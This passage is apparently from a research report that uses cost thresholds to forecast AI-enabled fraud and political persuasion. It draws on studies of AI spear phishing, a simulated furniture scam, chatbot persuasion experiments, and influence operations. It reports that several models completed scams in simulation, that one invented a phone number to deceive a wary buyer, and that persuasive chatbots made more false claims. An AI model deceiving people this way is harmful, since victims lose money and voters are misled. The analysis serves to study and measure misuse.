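| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
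| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Extending the trend in November 2023 would have given a price of about $7 for the following May, when the actual price was 13 cents. A new forecast made the same way in May would have put the price at almost zero by December, but the price fell by only a cent.

A gain in reliability can cause an even bigger jump, because an agent's task has many steps and one mistake can ruin the whole task. This table assumes that a task has 30 steps, each equally likely to succeed, and that every try costs 60 cents in tokens, whether or not it succeeds.

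| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 30 work | Token cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | $14.15 |
| 95% | 21% | $2.80 |
| 99% | 74% | $0.81 |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% cuts the cost of a finished task 17-fold with no change in token prices. It may also lower the cost floor by removing some of the human labour, since an agent that fails most of the time needs someone to check every attempt, while one that seldom fails can run unattended.

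Developers' own measures of progress may not reveal such a jump in advance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a curve of pretraining loss at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It helps to forecast how strong a model will be at that point, but it does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A forecaster has to run the task itself on each new model and record how often the model finishes it, as well as the price. In the table, the step from 90% to 95% cuts the cost fivefold while the task is still far too expensive for the parcel gang.

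## Applying the method to AI-enabled fraud

AI can now hold a scam conversation for a few cents, so the price method predicts a surge in scams wherever labour costs made an attempt unprofitable.

### What a human conversation costs

The largest known workforces in online fraud are in scam compounds, guarded sites that first appeared in Southeast Asia. Recruiters lure many workers there with fake job offers, and the compounds' operators then hold them and force them to commit fraud. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin from a UN crime research institute, estimates that at least 300,000 people are in compounds in the region that has about three quarters of the known sites. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that by late 2025 the trafficked workers came from nearly 80 countries, up from 66 early that year, and that compounds had also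 appeared in the Middle East, West Africa and Central America.

A gang that uses forced labour still has to pay for recruiters, guards, food, rent and bribes. No reliable figure exists for the total. If we assume it is $36 a day per worker, each hour of a 12-hour day costs the gang $3.

The money the workers bring in gives a rough ceiling. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) cites an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, that scammers took $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. If 300,000 people working 3,600 hours a year had earned all of it, each hour would have brought in about $16. The true figure could be well above or below that, because other gangs took some of the money and compounds also collect money in other forms.

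At $3 an hour, a ten-minute chat with a marketplace buyer costs 50 cents. A romance-baiting scam, in which a fake friend or lover steers the victim into a fake investment, might take 20 hours over several weeks and cost $60.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, with an average loss of about $117,000. Even if only one long conversation in 200 led to a payment, the labour would cost $12,000 per victim, or about a tenth of the loss. These scams were already profitable with human workers, and the number of workers a gang could recruit and hold probably limited their scale. AI could remove that limit without the cost of an attempt crossing the break-even point.

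The marketplace scam takes only $70 from each victim. If the gang keeps half, at least one in 70 of its 50-cent chats has to succeed to cover the labour. A lower price per chat should make the most difference to whether an attempt is worth making in small scams like this one.

People still seem to do much of the work in the large scams. Burns Koven testified that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, and treated this as evidence of where the scammers are. Like the holiday dip in robocalls, the drop also suggests that human workers matter, though the people who move the money may be away that week too.

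### Personalised phishing in 2024

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written phishing on 101 people recruited in and around universities. The researchers' tool searched the web for information about each target, wrote a personalized email and sent it. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and split them at random into four groups.

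Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails both got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked and corrected got 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from 35% to 71%, so they may be more or less effective than the experts' emails. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The lead over ordinary phishing is unlikely to be due to chance.

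The difference in cost was much clearer. The researchers did the AI's research and writing by hand for four targets, which took 34 minutes per target. At $5.47 an hour, the study's figure for Russian wages, that is about $3.10 per email, compared with about 4 cents for the AI.

The study's profit estimate for an automated email starts with the expected income:

53.8% who click × 2.35% of clicks that pay × $136 per victim = $1.72

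Each email costs 14 cents: 4 cents for the AI, 1 cent for web domains (filters block domains that send too much) and 9 cents for a minute of human time. That leaves a profit of $1.58 per email. The researchers valued the work of building the tool at $16,120, so a phisher would need about 10,200 targets to recover it.

The 2.35% conversion rate is the weak point. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click earns a phisher money, so they used the median rate at which visitors to lawful websites become customers. They used the real estate rate for their low case and the food and drink rate for their high case. The last row of this table adds a lower rate that they did not consider.

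| Share of clicks that pay | Profit per email | Targets needed to recover the cost of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | $5.64 | 2,859 |
| 2.35% | $1.58 | 10,213 |
| 0.6% | 30 cents | 54,123 |
| 0.1% | Loss of 7 cents | Never |

The true rate could be higher than 2.35%, because typing in a password is easier than buying a house or groceries. It could also be much lower, because sign-in codes protect many accounts and a phisher still has to turn access into money. The study assumes that the phisher keeps the whole $136 and spends no time collecting it, and acknowledges that omitting this time probably overstates the profits.

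An expert's phishing email, which costs half an hour of Russian wages, breaks even only if 3.7% of clicks lead to a payment. An automated email breaks even at 0.19%, excluding the cost of the tool. AI therefore made personalised phishing profitable at conversion rates about 19 times lower than before, and this result doesn't depend on the borrowed rate.

A forecaster who accepted the middle estimate in November 2024 would have concluded that personalised phishing was already profitable. Using the two-year window from the past cases, they would have predicted take-off by November 2026.

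### What a scam conversation costs now

In Squire's simulated furniture scam, the average cost was about 2.5 cents per payment, but costs varied more than a hundredfold between models. The costs below cover both the seller and the buyer, so a scammer would pay less.

| Model | Buyers who paid, of 120 | Most wary buyers who paid, of 30 | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 104 | 15 | 0.1 cents |
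| Nemotron | 92 | 3 | 0.3 cents |
| Qwen | 89 | 1 | 0.4 cents |
| GLM | 102 | 12 | 0.4 cents |
| Sonnet | 78 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Muse | 58 | 0 | 3.4 cents |
| Kimi | 99 | 19 | 3.8 cents |
| GPT | 90 | 0 | 5.4 cents |
| Opus | 25 | 0 | 13.3 cents |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | No payments |

Refusals did little to raise the price, because the cheapest models almost never refused. The first four models in the table, all open-weight, refused in one of 480 conversations. Grok refused every time, and Muse often stopped selling and warned the buyer. Opus usually stayed in the role but agreed to be paid on delivery, which protected the buyer just as well. A forecaster who counted only refusals would overestimate how often Opus completes the scam.

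The cost of a conversation is a fairly good estimate of the cost in real fraud, because tokens cost the same whoever reads the messages. Half of the successful conversations ended by the third turn, and real people may take longer to decide, but a conversation that cost ten times as much would still cost about 15 cents.

The payment rate doesn't carry over to real buyers. Squire instructed all its buyers to want the furniture and to be willing to pay for delivery, and varied only how much reassurance they needed. The three less wary types paid in 76% of conversations and the most wary type in 17%. The overall rate of 61% therefore depends on using equal numbers of each type, and nobody knows the mix among real buyers.

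Some of the simulated buyers also behaved in ways that people would not. In 16 conversations, Kimi gave the wary buyer an invented phone number, and the buyer paid every time, though a real buyer could have called the number. In a few others, the seller gave a genuine warning about scams, and the buyer, played by the same model as the seller, dismissed it as an attempt to hijack its instructions.

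A real gang would also pay for marketplace accounts. Suppose an account costs $5 and lasts 20 chats, which adds 25 cents to the cost of each chat. This table shows the conversion rate a gang needs if it keeps $35 of each $70 payment.

| Costs included | Human worker at 50 cents a chat | AI at 1.5 cents a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Conversation and account | 1 in 47 | 1 in 132 |

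AI cuts the cost of the conversation by 97% but the cost of the whole attempt by only 65%. If the marketplace closed accounts after five chats, an attempt with AI would cost just over a dollar, more than the 75 cents a human-run attempt costs when accounts last longer.

Squire describes a 2024 experiment in which Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. Automated phone fraud has therefore been technically possible for two years, but the number of robocalls has stayed flat in that time.

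The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, by Mai and colleagues, use multi-turn romance scam and impersonation scenarios in which the model advises a would-be scammer and does not talk to the victim. They measure how much AI helps a person commit fraud, so they are more useful for judging how many beginners could start than for estimating the price of each conversation with a victim.

### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

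INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, a figure a forecaster might hope to use instead of these calculations. The press release gives no source for it, but the full assessment calls it an estimate and cites a January article from Chainalysis.

Burns Koven, who heads Chainalysis's work on cyber threats, explained the figure to a US Senate committee that month. Chainalysis looked for scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had paid Chinese-language sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software. These scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams with no visible payment of this kind. The ratio compares revenue rather than profit, since Chainalysis didn't subtract the cost of workers, accounts or money laundering.

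The comparison also can't show that AI caused the difference. Large, well-organised gangs are more likely to buy AI tools, and they would probably take in more money than other gangs even without them. According to the same testimony, scams using phishing kits are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams using social media accounts bought in bulk are 238 times more effective. Simple kits cost less than $25, so if they multiplied a scammer's income by 688, hardly anyone would work without one. Most of those gaps must come from differences between the gangs that buy the products and those that don't, and some of the 4.5-fold gap for AI probably does too.

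Chainalysis could also make the opposite error. If scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels or run a free model, Chainalysis would count their scams among those without AI.

Scams linked to AI sellers had median revenue of $4,838 a day and received an average of 35.1 payments, compared with $518 and 3.89 payments for the others. That is roughly $138 per payment for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the rest. Dividing a median by an average is crude, but the result suggests that the AI-linked gangs earned more by collecting more payments, not larger ones. Cheaper conversations would produce this pattern, but so would a bigger staff.

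Chainalysis is well placed to test whether AI tools raise a gang's revenue, because its data include the date of each purchase. It could compare the change in each gang's revenue after it first paid for AI tools with the change over the same period for similar gangs that bought them later.

### Fraud since the price fell

Complaints to the FBI rose 17% in 2025, from 859,532 to just over a million, and reported losses rose 26%, to $20.9 billion. The 2024 complaint count comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026). The table covers the main types of fraud, and its last column gives the share of 2025 complaints that mention AI.

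| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025 | Mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | +87% | 0.8% |
| Investment | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% | 6.0% |
| Tech support | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 | +33% | 1.2% |
| Romance | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | +29% | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | +16% | 0.5% |
| Goods not paid for or delivered | 50,523 | 49,572 | 56,478 | +14% | 1.1% |
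| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | −1% | 0.4% |

None of these types doubled in 2025, so none met the take-off rule. Government impersonation came closest, but fewer than one in 100 of those complaints mentioned AI. Non-delivery, the category closest to Squire's furniture scam, grew more slowly than complaints overall.

Phishing looks different when measured by losses, which rose from $19 million in 2023 to $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025. A forecaster would expect this if AI made each email more convincing without increasing the number of emails. But the FBI may have changed how it records these complaints, since people over 60 made 1% of them in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Losses for everyone else still rose ninefold, so such a change can't explain the whole increase. Complaints that mention AI account for about 5% of the 2025 phishing losses.

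Other series show growth but no doubling. Losses reported to the FTC reached a record $15.9 billion in 2025, while the number of fraud reports rose by about 15%. Burns Koven says that cryptocurrency scams took in more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, so the 2025 total of $17 billion is at most about 40% above any earlier year in that period. Impersonation scams, which are part of that total, took in about 15 times as much as in 2024. Some of that growth came from fake road-toll texts sent with rented kits, a type of scam that needs little conversation.

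British fraud figures are mixed. INTERPOL cites a City of London Police assessment for 2024–25 in which fraud losses rose 33% in a year, to about $3.5 billion. Jagtiani and colleagues reported that cases in which criminals tricked people into sending a bank transfer fell 20% in 2024. The police total covers more kinds of fraud and a later period, so both figures could be right.

### What the AI label can show

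The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). This was the first year the FBI used an AI label, so there is no growth rate yet. The label also covers more than fraud, including 763 complaints about harassment, and about 40% of the labelled complaints don't appear under any of the listed crime types.

These complaints have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because victims of investment fraud, who lose the most, mention AI more often. Within each type of fraud, the differences are smaller and inconsistent:

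| Type | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Investment | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Tech support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |

The first row is based on only 135 complaints that mention AI. Revenue per gang could still be much higher, because a gang could use AI to find more victims without taking more from each one.

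The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. It treats the gap as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But complaints about scams run entirely by people wouldn't mention AI either, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much AI use went unnoticed.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI fraud losses were $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million, and the federation's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency crime are also 7.1 times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied all three by the same allowance for under-reporting, so its estimate adds no new evidence about AI's share.

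### Why no surge is visible

A surge may have begun without showing up in the statistics. The method predicts the largest effect in small scams, and someone who loses $70 on patio furniture is unlikely to report it to the FBI. The furniture scam could have grown tenfold without much effect on the non-delivery count.

Large scams also take time to show up in complaint figures. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. People don't complain until they know they have been scammed, so some victims whom scammers first approached in 2025 will appear only in the figures for 2026 or 2027.

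The other possibility is that the number of conversations gangs can hold no longer limits fraud, and that they now run short of accounts, ways to cash out, or payments that get past the banks. Losses in Singapore give this some support. INTERPOL reports that they fell in 2025, to about $721 million, although AI was as cheap for gangs targeting Singapore as for those targeting Americans. Something else must have held fraud back there, but the figures don't show what.

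Banks can stop a large share of a theft when they hear of it quickly. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze $1.16 billion, and they froze 58% of it. A freeze can also stop later thefts that use the same account. After the FBI flagged an account in March, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to it in April, and the bank was able to recall the money. But the money frozen in 2025 was only about 3% of reported losses, so this process can't be what limits fraud in general.

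Cryptocurrency losses count against cash-out as the main limit on fraud. Victims can rarely reverse cryptocurrency payments, so if bank checks were holding fraud back, these losses should have grown faster than the rest. They rose 22% in 2025, while other reported losses rose about 30%. However, cryptocurrency fraud was already very large, which may have slowed its growth.

The remaining explanations are accounts, or a lag while gangs learn to use the software. The spread of compounds fits a lag, since gangs that could replace their workers with AI would have less reason to traffic new workers. For large scams, a lag is the best guess. For small scams, where the predicted effect is largest, the statistics are weakest and don't provide enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

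### Data that would settle it

Marketplaces, dating apps and banks hold most of the missing data. The table shows what each data series should look like under the two explanations.

| Series | If a surge is under way | If accounts, cash-out or bank checks set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scam chats that reach a person, per month | Rises quickly | Stays flat, or rises without more payments |
| Chats per account before it is closed | Steady or rising | Low or falling |
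| Fraudulent payments | Completed payments rise | Stopped payments rise, completed ones do not |
| Share of each payment that money mules keep | Roughly steady | Rises as gangs compete for mules |
| People in surveys who lost under $500 | Rises quickly | Stays flat |

No single row is enough, because chats per account could fall when a marketplace improves its checks, even if gangs open enough new accounts to make up for it. Counting the chats that reach a person would show whether this had happened.

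Researchers could collect some of this data with decoy buyers on marketplaces and dating apps, as others have done with decoy phone lines. If the decoys answered every approach in the same way, changes in how often scammers wrote, how fast they replied and at what hours would show whether software was replacing human scammers. An account that answers hundreds of people within seconds at any time of day is probably run by software.

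The Chinese New Year dip, which Chainalysis already tracks, could serve the same purpose for the large scams. If the dip shrinks while yearly revenue climbs steeply, AI has removed labour as a limit. If it shrinks while revenue stays flat, gangs have replaced workers with software, and something other than labour limits how much they can take.

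## Applying the method to AI-enabled persuasion

Campaigns, lobby groups and foreign governments pay for political persuasion from a budget rather than expecting voters to pay them. They spend it on whatever buys the most influence, so the threshold for AI is the price per supporter of the next best method, such as advertising or canvassing. If ads win supporters at $100 each, few campaigns will pay for a chatbot that wins them at $120, but many might if it wins them at $80.

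Crossing this threshold should change less in persuasion than in fraud. Scammers can reinvest their profits in more scams, whereas a campaign with $1 million still has only $1 million when prices fall. If switching to a chatbot cuts the price of winning a supporter from $100 to $80, the campaign wins 12,500 supporters instead of 10,000. If one chatbot conversation in 20 wins a supporter, the campaign goes from no such conversations to 250,000 but wins only a quarter more supporters.

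The next best method also depends on who is paying. A candidate can buy television time, but for a foreign government that wants to hide its involvement, the alternative to AI may be a team of paid commenters.

The price of changing one mind combines the price of producing a message with the price of getting it in front of someone:

price per mind changed = (price of producing a message + price of reaching one person) ÷ share of people reached who change their minds

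AI has made messages much cheaper to produce. It has lowered the cost of reaching people far less, and reaching people usually costs more than producing the message.

### Producing a message

In 2020, participants in a workshop on language models disagreed about whether machine-written disinformation would be cheaper than paying people to write it. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated both costs. Reports on Russian propaganda firms put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. A language model could write one for about a cent.

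At the time, a person usually had to check the drafts. AI therefore saved money only if:

(cost of reviewing a draft + AI cost of a draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable < cost of writing a post by hand

Suppose a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, so each review costs about 9 cents. If half the AI's drafts are usable, a post costs about 20 cents. If only a fifth are, it costs 49 cents, more than writing it by hand. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 sets of assumptions and found that, on average, AI began to save money when a quarter of its drafts were usable. With three quarters usable, it saved about $3 million over 10 million posts.

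Developers can watch for propagandists and close their accounts. In Musser's model, they would have to catch between 1% and 10% of outputs to make writing by hand cheaper again. If an open-weight model performed 90% as well, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to a campaign of 10 million posts, or less than 2.5 cents per post.

But the cost of writing probably wasn't limiting propaganda. Twitter's data on state-linked fake accounts suggest that Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, and Iran and Russia about 5 million each. Some of these were automated, including many quotations from the Quran. Governments could evidently post millions of messages before good language models existed, so cheaper writing gives little reason to expect a surge in propaganda.

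### Accounts and attention

Musser warns that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its content. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) track the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

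| Country or platform | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Britain | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |

The researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, each verified account could therefore cost four times as much with the first vendor at the same list price.

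These prices are still too low to stop anyone on most platforms. The university mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to hold automated conversations. Verifying all of them at 10 cents each would cost $114.

Accounts add a significant minimum cost when each one reaches few people before the platform closes it. Suppose a WhatsApp account costs $1.02 and can contact 20 strangers, and one in 50 strangers replies. Each conversation then costs $2.55 in accounts, however cheap the AI is.

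Demand for these accounts seems to rise before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps show the user's phone number, so an account needs a local number to look local. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections, perhaps because someone can register an account in a country where verification is cheap and use it in another.

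A new account also has no audience. In 2022, about ten euros could buy 200 fake comments or 90,000 fake views, but fake views come from software and don't reach voters. Reaching real people costs more. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views for unskippable YouTube ads. Campaign professionals put the price in the 2024 election at about $50 per thousand, or 5 cents a view.

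### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues first compared chatbots with conventional persuasion in two survey experiments. In one, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, or discussed the same proposal with a chatbot. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the other experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

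The researchers then measured what it cost to get people to talk to a chatbot. They assumed that each conversation had the same lasting effect of 5 points, so 20 conversations would change one mind.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per mind changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers | $2.39 | $48 |

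The AI accounted for only about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation. If it had been free, the $74 in the first row would have dropped to $73.

For conventional ads, Chen and colleagues estimated $100 per mind changed, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. The result depends on how much of an ad's effect in a survey, where people have to watch it, survives in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident. At 5 cents a view, each answer leads to a different price:

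| Share of the survey effect that ads keep | Cost per mind changed by ads |
|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 |
| 2% | $50 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.70 |

The chatbot, by contrast, kept 100% of its survey effect in the calculation, although people who came through the Meta ads were less willing to engage with it than the survey-takers. At the experts' median answer, the chatbot costs about seven to ten times as much as ads. A forecaster therefore can't conclude from this study that chatbots have crossed the threshold, and the median answer suggests they haven't.

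The number of people who will talk to a chatbot is also limited. Of 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot, or fewer than one in 100. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would change 57,000 people's minds about a policy. They call these votes, but a voter who changes their mind about college fees may still vote for the same candidate.

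### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost of changing each person's mind, even if getting their attention cost the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasiveness of 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes.

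| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of the same model, GPT-4o, with different training by its developer | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
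| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

Most of these gains cost little. Choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The extra drafts multiply the token cost, but tokens are a tiny part of the total cost of a conversation.

People have worried about personalisation more than these results justify. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three earlier trials, none of which found that targeted AI messages worked significantly better than untargeted ones. The much larger 2025 study found a benefit, but never more than one point.

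Chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the most persuasive ones were less accurate. Combining the best methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Being false didn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

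The effects of AI persuasion fade, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. At the $2.39 that a conversation cost on Prolific, the price per mind changed would be about $19 on the day and $126 by the follow-up. Before comparing prices, a forecaster has to decide how long a change of mind must last. A campaign can avoid much of the decay by talking to people just before they vote, but reaching them costs most then because other campaigns are competing for their attention.

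In the 2026 study, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It also raised over three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

AI has therefore crossed the threshold for text conversations. A 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in labour even at the £12 an hour the study paid ordinary participants, compared with a few pence for AI. Campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI for two-way texting, but a campaign that replaces its human texters with AI still has to find people who will reply.

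### Can long conversations overcome attention and prior belief?

Some expect cheap AI to have little political effect because most people ignore politics and already hold firm views. Others think a patient conversation can change views that an ad can't, and that AI makes such conversations available to everyone.

The experiments suggest that firm beliefs are not the main obstacle to persuasion. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders. Many of them may have had weak opinions on the policies, so the results are weaker evidence about whether AI can change party loyalty or the choice of a president.

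Attention is a much better candidate for what limits scale. Hackenburg and colleagues called it a critical bottleneck in 2025, because their participants were paid to take part and voters aren't. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message that people read, but recruiting someone on Prolific for a conversation costs nearly 50 times as much as showing an ad. Conversations therefore persuade more per dollar only if people barely notice ads. Some voters may ignore ads that much, but they are also unlikely to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy.

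The best counterargument is that people already talk to chatbots by choice. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of these political queries were requests for facts, and only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Even so, the company that runs a popular chatbot can reach these people without paying for ads or fake accounts.

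Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2026 that developers could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Outsiders can't buy that access by running a cheaper model, and the cost of getting people's attention still sets a minimum on what they spend. A developer's cost per mind changed could already be very low. Forecasters should treat these as separate abuses, because a falling token price is almost no help in predicting when a developer might misuse its position.

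### Election alarms and what followed

Campaigns spent little on promoting AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, although, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) flooding voters. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which must therefore have been below about $62,000. The 2024 figure would leave out anything that campaigns didn't promote as an ad, including the robocall that imitated President Biden.

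Spending on AI ads clearly rose sharply between 2024 and 2026. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, of more than 220 ads with AI-generated material. Dividing the $187 million in spending by 220 gives about $850,000 per ad. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different counts, but promotion plainly cost far more than any AI tool.

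Campaigns may have used AI to make ads they would have paid to run anyway, so the spending doesn't show that they advertised more because of AI. It does suggest that they found ads a good use of AI, as we would expect from the $7 estimate, although a count of ads doesn't measure what they spent on chatbots.

The alarm returned before the 2026 vote, in headlines such as *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported a different worry, that voters would begin to doubt genuine material. After the vote, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) concluded that the ads had not changed votes. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race, and Republicans lost heavily even though their side ran about 90%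 of the AI ads.

Those results rule out an overwhelming effect but not a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the effect of an ad that moved one voter in 200 would be too small to detect in a national swing. Loss of trust in genuine material might not show up in the results.

Safeguards are unlikely to explain the lack of a visible effect on voters, who were hard to persuade even though fakes were easy to make. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which chatbots rejected election conspiracy theories but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that several chatbots also responded to test prompts with realistic photos of election fraud, such as one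 of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

AI can help covert operations reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Iranian and one Russian campaign that used ChatGPT. Ahmed reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. When an editor accepts an article, it reaches the outlet's readers for free, so in this case better writing lowered the cost of reaching people as well as the cost of producing the message.

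The Russian operation still relied on people. It set up a fake research centre and recruited staff in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). These recruits produced much of the centre's published material themselves. The operators seem to have wanted credibility, which they could not get from cheap text alone.

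Neither case suggests mass-scale use, since 100 articles is very few compared with the millions of tweets that governments posted before 2022. But OpenAI can catch only people who use its own models. Operators who expect to be watched can switch to open-weight models, so a fall in OpenAI's reported cases wouldn't prove that such operations had become rarer.

### What would count as mass-scale

A threshold for mass-scale persuasion should reflect influence as well as volume, because posts that nobody reads have no effect. One option is to base it on the number of conversations needed to move national opinion by one point, which could decide a close election. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, the abuse would be mass-scale once 20% of adults a year had a political conversation with an AI whose operator was secretly trying to change their minds.

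In the United States, that means about 52 million conversations. At $2.39 to $3.68 each, they would cost between $124 million and $191 million, about what campaigns spent promoting AI ads in 2026, so a large campaign could afford them. But if people responded to the $1 offer at the rate Chen and colleagues observed, showing it to every American adult would produce only about 2.3 million conversations, less than a twentieth of the number needed.

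No existing public series measures this directly:

| Series | What it could show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys on chatbot use | Share of adults who ask chatbots about elections | Whether anyone tried to persuade them |
| Counts of AI ads and spending on them | Growth in open campaigning with AI | Private conversations and covert accounts |
| Prices and stocks of fake accounts | Demand before an election | How many people the accounts reach |
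| AI companies' reports on influence operations | New methods and the countries behind them | Operations on other models, or ones nobody caught |

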